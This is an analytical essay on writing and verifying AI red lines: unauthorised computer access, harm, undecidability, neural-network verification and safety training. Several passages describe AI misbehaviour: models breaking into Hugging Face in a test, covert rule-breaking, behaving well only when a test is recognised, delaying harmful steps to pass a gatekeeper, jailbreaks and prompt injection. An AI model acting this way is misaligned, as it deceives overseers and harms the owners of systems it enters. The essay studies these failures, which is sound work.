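A ban on self-replication can be defined fairly precisely. An inspector can often establish whether a system has copied its weights to another machine, and the answer doesn't depend on the country. But developers routinely start extra copies of their models to meet demand, and an agent may start other agents to split up a task. The council's wording forbids a system to copy itself "autonomously", so the rule would need to specify how much human permission makes a copy acceptable. The harm is also less obvious than in the other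 cases, since an extra copy hurts nobody by itself and the objection is that it makes the system harder to shut down.

Helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable almost everywhere, but the council members admitted that such help is hard to define. Whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what they intend and what they already know. An explanation of how to grow a virus might be routine for a vaccine researcher but the missing step for a terrorist, and the model receives the same question from both.

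Discrimination is the hardest of these behaviours to define precisely. The council members noted that the protected categories vary between jurisdictions and uses. For example, insurers in most American states may charge men and women different premiums for car insurance, but insurers in the European Union may not. Even within one country, a lender can approve the same share of applicants from two groups or apply the same risk limit to everyone, but it usually can't do both if the groups differ in average risk.

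Most people would agree that an AI system should not break into computers. Most countries make breaking into computers a crime, although their intelligence agencies do it too. A ban is hard to state precisely because it has to define "unauthorised" access.

### Unauthorised access to a computer

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. Congress passed the first version in 1984. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), as computers spread, prosecutors could apply this wording to nearly any undesirable conduct involving a computer, and the lower courts struggled with it for decades.

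In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by holding that a police officer with permission to use a database did not violate the law by using it for an improper purpose. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" approach, in which people break the law by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motives. Engineers could work with such a rule, since a program can check whether an account has permission to open a folder but cannot check a motive. However, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that the Court did not say that only technical barriers count. A contract clause might also put parts of a computer off limits, and that would be harder to check with a program.

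It is also unclear whose permission matters. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Users agree to this, but Amazon does not, and it sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. She relied on a 2016 decision that a platform can refuse another company access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, according to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*.

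Three Ninth Circuit appeal judges lifted her order in August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). They thought Amazon would probably lose because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, with the help of an assistant that was "a tool, not a person". They therefore did not decide whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects. The court left their ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

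The ruling depended on how the software works. The assistant runs on the user's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could control an assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be accessing Amazon's servers. An assistant that clicked the same buttons but ran on Perplexity's computers might therefore have a different legal status.

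Legislators could not copy this law unchanged into a red line for AI systems, because it applies to people and companies that act intentionally. Stockopedia reports that one judge asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and it is hard to say which person, if any, intended the break-in. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 does not address how to divide responsibility when several parties contributed to a break-in. A red line on behaviour would have to describe what the system does to the other machine, without relying on anyone's state of mind.

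Courts and verifiers also treat doubt in opposite ways, so the same words could forbid much less in court than in a safety check. The appeal judges said their reading was reinforced by a rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The verifier in the DNA example rejected any sequence it could not show to be safe enough. Each approach suits its purpose, since courts try to avoid punishing the innocent and verifiers are meant to avoid approving something dangerous.

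A security tester and a criminal may type identical commands. A hired tester has the owner's agreement, usually in a contract that lists the machines and dates it covers. Even without such an agreement, under a US Department of Justice (2022) policy, prosecutors should not charge people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. (The policy does not prevent civil lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*.) Nobody could fully check the last of these conditions at the moment of access, because it concerns what the researcher does later.

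An agent has to act on what it can find out at the time. Suppose a user asks it to test a hospital's server and shows it a letter of permission. The letter may be forged or expired, or the server may belong to a cloud company that never agreed to the test. A careful human tester might phone the hospital, and a developer could require its agent to get similar confirmation, but the agent would still have to know whom to ask.

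Better infrastructure would help establish whether an agent's access to a service is authorised. Access tokens let a user give an agent limited access and withdraw it later. But as *Delegation Rights* (2026) notes, tokens do not settle whether the user's permission overrides the platform's objection. An agent may not know that the platform objects. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, complain that platforms often block agents or degrade their access in secret. They want platforms to disclose their policies on agents, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. Their main concern is consumers' freedom to use agents, but disclosure would also let a program look up part of what determines whether access is authorised.

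For now, a developer could specify that an agent may connect only to machines on a list, with the credentials it has received, until a set date. A program can check every connection against that rule. But the rule does not exactly match a ban on unauthorised access, because it would keep the agent away from millions of public websites and would not stop it from deleting files on a listed machine.

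### Defining harm by comparison

Legislators could avoid listing forbidden acts if someone could define harm precisely. The obvious definition, that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, fails in some cases. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so by this definition the drone did not harm them.

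*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles such cases with a more careful account of causation. It describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each affects the others. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one changes the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. The rebels never attacked, so one can hold that fixed, remove the bomb, and find that the refugees survive. The bomb therefore caused their deaths.

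The definition also needs a value for each outcome, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default value, which is roughly what the person was entitled to expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default and taking that action instead of some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one. The harm is "strict" if the alternative would have turned out at least as well for the person as the action did.

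Whether an action counts as strict harm can depend on which alternatives the model includes. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. They will collide in 8 seconds, and the manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Suppose the outcome has a value of 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he is injured by the fence, and 0 if he suffers the worse injury from a collision. If the only alternative in the model is to do nothing, the car did not strictly harm Bob, because he would have ended up with 0 instead of 0.5. But Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If the model includes that alternative and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him, because he would have ended up with 1.

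The choice of default can also change whether an act counts as harm. According to Beckers and colleagues, a diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead, such as following clinical guidelines. This might suit regulators, who already write such guidelines. But Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who followed the guidelines would then never count as harming a patient, even if the drug caused a rare and terrible reaction.

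Comparing harm to different people also requires choosing how to combine it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) warns that adding up everyone's expected harm can give counterintuitive answers. By that method, killing one person for certain would be no worse than exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each.

Beckers and colleagues claim only to identify exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, not to settle the dispute. This is useful to legislators, who could decide in advance that manufacturers must compare a car's action with the alternative of alerting the driver. However, they would need to make a similar decision for every kind of situation. That may be feasible for cars on a motorway, but it is hard to imagine for everything people ask a chatbot.

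### Why examples do not pin down a rule

Developers mostly teach language models through examples, so they don't have to write a complete definition. But a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. For example, the CoinRun agent's training fitted "reach the end of the level" as well as it fitted "reach the coin".

The same problem affects tests. Suppose an agent has passed 1,000 tests in which it could have entered a forbidden machine, and every forbidden machine displayed a login page. The agent may have learned to stay out of machines whose owners have not granted access, to stay out of machines with login pages, or to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. The tests cannot distinguish these rules because all three predict the same results.

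Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about "normative indistinguishability" in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two rules produce the same behaviour in every situation a test covers but different behaviour elsewhere, the test results cannot show which rule the system follows, even if the test is repeated. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that the system could have learned either rule, and it does not estimate how likely the unsafe one is. Santos-Grueiro also showed that such a system is possible by training a small language model to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent situations without the signal.

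The paper also gives a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use. If the system's inputs carry I bits of information about whether it is being tested, the probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I). Tests that look exactly like real use make I zero, so the behaviour must be the same. If I is 0.005 bits, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. To be sure from this formula that the chance of a break-in rises by no more than one in a million after release, a developer would need to reduce I to about half a trillionth of a bit, which is far too small to measure.

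A written definition helps testers see what to vary, though it does not remove this problem. For example, a tester who knows that the rule concerns the owner's permission will think to test machines without login pages.

### Narrow rules and broad ones

Some existing prohibitions on AI are much broader than others. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) cites the European Union's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. An inspector can look for the software that collects the images, but a company that bought its photographs from school photographers would apparently escape the ban, even if its database was just as intrusive. The paper also cites a United Nations resolution urging countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The resolution covers many more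 abuses, but no program can check whether a system complies, and experienced lawyers may disagree.

Legislators could combine a general ban on unauthorised access, which courts would enforce after a violation, with narrower specifications that a regulator writes and developers must meet before release. Traffic laws similarly combine a general offence of careless driving with speed limits. Meeting the specification should not excuse a developer whose system breaks the general rule, or developers will have little reason to prevent unauthorised access that the specification doesn't cover. Even so, the guarantee before release would cover only the specification.

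Researchers could measure how well a specification matches a broad rule. They could collect a few thousand records of agents using other people's computers, including borderline cases, and ask experienced lawyers to judge separately whether each agent had authorisation. If the lawyers often disagreed, the rule would be too unclear for anyone to guarantee compliance. If they mostly agreed, engineers could write a specification and test how often it matched the lawyers' judgments in new cases, including some devised by people looking for gaps. This would probably work less well for advice on biological weapons, because whether the advice is forbidden often depends on who is asking. For computer access, a court or legislature would first have to decide whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects, since lawyers cannot be expected to agree on a question the law leaves open.

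## Can compliance be proved mathematically?

Even if legislators write a rule precise enough for a program to check, such as that an agent may connect only to machines on a list, a developer still has to show that its system will always obey it. Tests can show that the agent obeyed in a million tasks, but a guarantee for every possible task needs a proof. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can settle such questions for all programs. Proofs about particular programs can still be possible, so writers who conclude from this result that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI go too far. For today's language models, the size of the networks is a more immediate obstacle than this result.

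### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checking program can always tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way. This is known as the halting problem, and mathematicians call it undecidable because no program can answer it correctly in every case.

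In the 1950s Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly sort every program into the two groups. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would interest a legislator: whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed set.

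In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied the same reasoning to harm. They imagined a program that works on a puzzle and harms people only if it finishes. The program is dangerous if the puzzle has a solution and safe if it doesn't. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell whether any puzzle has a solution, which would solve the halting problem. So no perfect harm checker can exist, and they concluded that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence.

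The weak step is the last one, where Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and infer that nobody could check whether it is safe. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, yet an engineer can stop it from connecting to other computers by removing its network hardware. Even Yampolskiy, who argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but thought such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but the theorem does not support this judgement about usefulness.

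### A gatekeeper for programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a situation closer to today's agents. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, such as connecting to an unlisted machine. He calls this operation "opening the safe". The gatekeeper must support each decision with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

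Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover every violation of a "never" rule but not every case of compliance. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program in isolation until the forbidden operation occurs, and the number of steps serves as the certificate. A program that has run for a thousand steps without incident may still break the rule on the next. Some safe programs are easy to certify, such as those that contain no instruction to open the safe. But any set of certificates that covered all the safe programs would also cover some dangerous ones.

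His best example uses Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. The program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an even number that is not such a sum. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. So nobody knows whether the program is safe, even though it is only a few lines long and a student could read it. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without finding a violation. The same kind of test did catch a control program, triggered by a square number of at least one million, at step 1,001.

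Some rules are harder still, because a finite record of a program's behaviour can't always confirm either compliance or violation. Suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. No finite record can show that it will answer all future customers, or that a customer who is still waiting will wait forever. Pérez-Acle proves the same for a rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Legislators who want checkable rules should therefore be careful with duties that have no deadline.

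### Time limits and approved lists

A deadline makes all these questions decidable. To find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sealed environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can read the code of every program and always give the right answer in a second. His proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. A program runs the checker on its own code, and if the checker finishes early, the program uses the remaining time to do the opposite of the checker's prediction. A checker that is always right must therefore take about as long, in the worst case, as running the program until the deadline.

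A real computer has finite memory, so in principle its behaviour is always decidable, even without a deadline, but deciding it can take too many steps to be practical. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a program could be written that forces an infallible checker to take a number of steps on that scale.

The gatekeeper can avoid the difficulty by refusing every program that it cannot certify. The Linux operating system does this with a component that admits small extensions to its core only if it can prove them safe. The verifier in the earlier DNA example also worked this way, rejecting harmless sequences whose risk was too uncertain. A list of programs approved this way can be completely reliable, but it always omits some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for a crude list that admitted only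 machines containing no forbidden operation. It let through 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A less crude list would admit more, though his theorem implies that any list would omit some safe program about as long as the checker.

### How often the obstacle arises

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to see how often a short trial run would give the wrong answer. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a trial of 8 steps missed 30.2%, a trial of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a trial of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A trial of 64 steps missed two programs in the whole collection, and trials of 128 steps or more missed none. (These figures leave out programs whose true behaviour he could not establish.)

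In a separate simulation, he used the method with the clock to write a program against each of eight checkers. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong about the program written against it, at every time limit he tried.

The second simulation matters more for AI safety. Random strings of instructions don't resemble the programs an agent writes, so the reassuring figures may not apply to those programs. An agent trying to get a program past a gatekeeper could also delay the harmful step on purpose. Malware writers already do this because they know that security companies run suspicious files for only a few minutes.

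### What the theorems leave open

All these results concern a checker that has to be right about every possible program. They do not show that any particular AI system is dangerous or how likely it is to do harm, nor do they rule out proving that a particular system is safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this when it uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's on the limits of proof to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Turing's theorem also applies to the languages people use to write spreadsheets and aircraft software, and most of these programs behave predictably because their developers designed them to.

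The theorems don't rule out proofs about particular programs, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since shown. To illustrate how hard programs are to analyse, they mentioned a class of tiny theoretical computers with five internal states. Mathematicians had a candidate for the one that runs longest before stopping, but could not prove that about 40 others would never stop. The general version of this problem is undecidable. In 2024, however, an online group of mostly amateur researchers produced a computer-checked proof that the candidate, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, does run longest.

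Melo and colleagues therefore recommend designing AI systems that can be checked. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes, so the halting problem does not arise. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2^L possible inputs, but there are far too many to test in practice. A message of 100 characters is about 800 bits, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰ different messages.

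An agent runs the network in a loop, feeding the results of each action back in, and this loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. Developers can easily add one, and many already limit how long an agent may run. But the agent could still do harm before the limit, or start another program elsewhere that keeps running after it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing the system will stop makes its alignment decidable but doesn't ensure that it is aligned.

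They also suggest a filter that examines each output and replaces any that breaks the rule with a harmless one. If the filter applies the rule correctly, it guarantees that no forbidden output gets through, without any proof about the network. But the filter needs a precise definition of the forbidden outputs, which is easy to write when the rule is a list of permitted machines but not when it forbids advice about weapons.

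### An argument from complexity

In April 2026 another theorem seemed to show that proofs must fail even for single decisions. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) combines an AI system's input, its output and the safety rule into one string of bits, x. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to describe them than to list them.

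Hasan proves that, for any sound system of proof and any large enough number n, nobody can prove a statement of the form "x complies with the rule and K(x) is greater than n". If someone could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the x in that statement. The program would contain little more than a description of the proof system and the number n, and a number like a million takes only about 20 bits to write down. The program would therefore be much shorter than n bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

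The proof is sound, but it depends entirely on the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that high complexity is unprovable in this way, and adding "x complies with the rule" to an unprovable claim leaves it unprovable. Compliance itself may still be provable. Suppose a car must not choose a speed above 50 km/h. The input may be a camera image full of random detail, which makes x extremely complex, but a checker can certify every compliant decision by reading only the chosen speed. This contradicts what Hasan infers from the theorem.

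Hasan's practical recommendation is better than his argument for it. He wants each output to come with its own proof of compliance, as in some versions of Guaranteed Safe AI, so that a checker has to verify only that proof. Whether a system can produce such proofs depends on the rule and on how the system was built.

### Verifying a neural network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard form of the problem. An engineer specifies which inputs are allowed and which outputs are forbidden. If the network is a function f, the question is whether any allowed input x makes f(x) forbidden. If none does, the network obeys the rule for every allowed input, including those nobody has tested.

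The engineer still has to write the specification. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need a neural network to recognise one. Engineers therefore tend to verify narrower properties, such as whether the network's answer stays the same when a picture is altered very slightly.

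A common method calculates bounds on what each part of the network can output. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 4 and has two neurons. Neuron A outputs x − 1, or zero if that is negative. Neuron B outputs 3 − x, or zero if that is negative. The network adds the two results, and the rule forbids any total above 5.

Neuron A can output at most 3, when x is 4. Neuron B can also output at most 3, when x is 0. Adding these bounds gives a maximum of 6, which is too high to prove that the network obeys the rule. The bound is loose because the two neurons never reach 3 for the same input. A verifier can tighten it by splitting the inputs into two ranges:

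- If x is between 0 and 2, A is at most 1 and B is at most 3, so the total is at most 4.
- If x is between 2 and 4, A is at most 3 and B is at most 1, so the total is again at most 4.

The two ranges cover every allowed input, so the network never breaks the rule. Splitting them again would show that the total never exceeds 3, its true maximum.

For networks built from neurons like these, a verifier can always get an exact answer by splitting the problem into enough cases. But each neuron can be either at zero or above it, so the number of cases can double with every neuron added. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 such neurons, using a method that ruled out most cases without examining them individually. If a verifier relies on bounds instead, the bounds usually get looser with each layer, until they are too loose to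 prove anything.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, has been one of the largest networks in the field's annual competition, but the properties to be proved concerned only changes to some of the pixels in particular photographs. Developers of the leading commercial language models do not publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The rules are also much harder to verify. A proof that a language model never helps an intruder would have to cover every conversation anyone might have with it.

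### Certifying part of a filter

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. It might be easier to verify than the language model because it only has to give each text a score, and the system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic language and tried to certify them. They built the classifiers from BERT and GPT-2, two older and smaller language models, and from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

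These classifiers convert a text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns the list into a score. Kezins and colleagues verified only the final layer. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, treated each resulting list as a point in a many-dimensional space, and drew a box around the points. The final layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results, so they could find the lowest score in the box by taking the value in each dimension that lowers the score most. If this score had been above the threshold, the classifier would have been guaranteed to block any text whose point fell in the box.

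None of the three classifiers passed, even when the researchers replaced the single box with several smaller ones. One reason is that each classifier had given very low scores, between 0.002 and 0.070, to some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes, so any box containing those texts was bound to fail. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in an earlier test, so the result shows how misleading a small test can be. But an ordinary test on all 10,000 texts would have revealed the same misses.

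Kezins and colleagues then settled for a probability. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would block. The shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the BERT classifier then also blocked about 59 of 100 harmless texts in the test.

A regulator could not use these percentages to work out how often the filter stops an attacker. They apply to toxic texts like those in the sample, while an attacker looks for unusual wording that the classifier will score as harmless. The certificate also doesn't cover the earlier layers, which determine each text's position in the space. If they place a cleverly worded request far from the known examples, a guarantee about the region around those examples doesn't cover it. The researchers also certified nothing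 for weapons or hacking, which are different subjects from toxic language.

### A rule that can be certified

Pérez-Acle argues that a law should require a system to do something observable before it acts, because a finite record can prove that it did so and nothing it does later can undo the proof. His examples include publishing a signed statement before acting and performing a particular check before writing any data. A finite record can't prove compliance with "never" or "always eventually" rules, so anyone who wants to enforce them has to accept a conservative list of approved programs, set a time limit, or control the program while it runs.

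For the rule about break-ins, legislators could require an agent to obtain and record a signed permission from a machine's owner before connecting to that machine. An inspector could then check the record without predicting anything about the agent. The law would have to apply to each connection separately, because a requirement that the agent never connect without permission is another "never" rule, which nobody could certify in advance for every agent. But a program that controls the network connection can check for a permission each time and refuse the connection if there is none.

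The record would not prove that the permission was genuine or that the agent did no damage once connected. A law could require a system to confirm that a user works at a registered laboratory before it answers certain questions about dangerous biology. An auditor could verify that the system made this check every time, but not that the user was honest about what the answers were for.

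## How reliably can language models be trained to avoid harm?

A program that controls the network connection can stop an agent from reaching machines that are not on an approved list, but no program can recognise every piece of dangerous advice. Developers depend on training the model to follow rules about advice and much else that a simple check cannot cover. Training has made many kinds of harmful behaviour much rarer, but how often models still fail varies enormously with the situation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seriously misbehaved in about one task in 1,600 in one set of tests and in nearly three runs in ten in another. Nobody can yet predict the failure rate in an untested situation.

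### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual version, if one answer scores two points more than another, raters should prefer it about 88% of the time.

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. A model that pursued the score alone might end up writing strange text that happens to fool the reward model, so the developer also penalises it for moving too far from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses this trade-off. Training tries to maximise

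average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model helps an intruder 10% of the time and refuses 90% of the time, refusing scores five points more than helping, and β is 1. After ideal training, the model will still help about once in 1,300 requests. To reduce this to once in a million, refusing would have to score about 11.6 points more than helping. No finite difference in reward would reduce the probability of helping to zero.

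The paper works out the highest reward any method could achieve for a given distance, and finds that a simple method, best-of-N, comes close. It generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. More sophisticated ways of raising the score would therefore gain little on the tasks tested, which were giving safe answers and writing summaries. But the limit assumes an ideal reward model, and a real one learns from fallible people. Raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and they cannot mark down a fault they don't notice. Training may then teach a model to flatter users or hide its mistakes.

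### Written principles and reasoning about rules

In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method that replaces many of the human ratings with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of new answers, and these choices supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

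Outsiders can read and criticise a constitution much more easily than thousands of separate ratings. But training with a constitution rewards answers that satisfy the model judging them, which may overlook the same faults as the model being trained. The principles can also conflict, as when an honest answer would help a criminal, and nobody can write rules in advance to settle every case.

OpenAI trains its models to reason about written rules before they answer. In deliberative alignment, the version it published in 2024, OpenAI gives a model a safety policy and has it answer many requests by working out how the policy applies to each. Another model scores the results. OpenAI then trains the first model to produce the high-scoring reasoning and answers without being shown the policy. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that is given the policy. OpenAI's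 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says reasoning helps its models follow such policies and resist attempts to get round them.

Reasoning should help most in unfamiliar cases, because a model that can apply a rule does not need to have seen a similar example. However, the model can still misjudge the facts, or state the rule correctly and then break it.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of whether this method reduces covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models on a short set of principles against such behaviour, and compared them before and after training in many situations unlike the training examples. Covert actions became far rarer but did not disappear. The trained models also wrote more often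 that they might be in a test, and when the researchers changed how often the models wrote this, the rate of covert actions changed too. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, in which case it would not fully carry over to real use.

### Removing knowledge and adjusting internal representations

A developer can also try to deprive a model of the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon, either by filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data or by "unlearning". Unlearning retrains a finished model to do badly on the dangerous subject while doing as well as before on everything else.

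Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so someone with a copy of the weights may be able to recover it with a little more training. Filtering seems more durable. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that filtered models withstood a good deal of retraining, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Both methods suit subjects that few people need to know about, such as how to make particular pathogens. They help little against hacking, because hackers use much the same skills as ordinary programmers.

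Other methods work on a model's activations, the numbers that represent a request as the model processes it. Researchers can compare the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, then shift the model's activations in the safer direction while it runs. They can also retrain the model so that activations associated with harmful answers lead to a refusal or to nonsense. Both methods target a pattern that usually accompanies harmful behaviour, so a harmful request that produces a different pattern may still get a harmful answer.

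### Can some prompt always bring the behaviour back?

Ideal training never reduces an answer's probability to zero. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues prove, within their own mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and that longer prompts can trigger it with higher probability. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it would then not protect against a determined attacker.

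The proof treats the model as a mixture of two writers, one careful and one harmful, and each sentence of a prompt as evidence about which one is writing. Suppose the harmful writer starts with a share of one in a million, and every sentence in the prompt is four times as likely to come from the harmful writer as from the careful one. After ten sentences the two are about equally likely, and after fifteen the harmful writer is about a thousand times likelier. If better training had reduced the harmful share to one in a billion, the attacker would need only five more sentences to reach the same odds. This is the most worrying part of the result, because a thousandfold reduction in the harmful share adds so little to the attacker's work.

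But a small remaining probability of harm is not enough for the theorem to apply. The harmful writer must also remain distinguishable from the careful one however long the prompt gets, and the model must keep responding to the evidence in the prompt. A program that ignores its prompt and gives a harmful answer at random one time in a million has some chance of doing harm, but no prompt can increase that chance. Real language models do respond to their prompts, so they may come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions, but how close would have to be measured. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the right prompt would be to find, whether it would fit within the model's maximum length, or whether a separate filter would catch it.

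Wolf and colleagues qualified their own result in a 2024 paper on adjusting a model's activations. Within a similar framework, they found that a strong enough adjustment can guarantee good behaviour, though it also makes the model less useful. The gain in safety grows in proportion to the strength of the adjustment, while the damage to usefulness grows with its square. Halving the adjustment would therefore keep half the gain and do a quarter of the damage. This favours gentle adjustments, but a guarantee may need a strong one.

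### How safeguards have fared under attack

In practice attackers have usually succeeded, though they have to work harder than they used to. In December 2025 AISI said it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But over successive models, the time its experts needed to find a method that worked across a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours.

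Developers now train models against automated attackers. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against two attacking programs, one that had been used in its training and one that had not, and the model refused most requests from both. This is better evidence than a test with only familiar attacks, although a human attacker may differ from both programs.

OpenAI also measured resistance to prompt injection, in which hostile instructions in a web page or file try to redirect an agent. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures about eighteenfold. Even at a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who makes about 330 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters OpenAI adds in its products.

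Models can also become easier to misuse from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's review of the next models' safety report, quotes OpenAI as having found "regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that people could more easily get the new models to break their rules. OpenAI responded by making both models more cautious about high-risk requests. A regulator therefore could not assume that a new version is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

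### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Developers are quite good at reducing a fault once they can measure it. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which describes an experiment on ten such faults, including deception, flattery and obeying hostile instructions in files. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier studies, proposed training methods, and tried each one for about half an hour on a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

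A separate program scored the results on three to five sets of test questions. It rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitor checked that the agents had not trained on the test questions. The researchers also kept one set of questions for each fault hidden from the agents.

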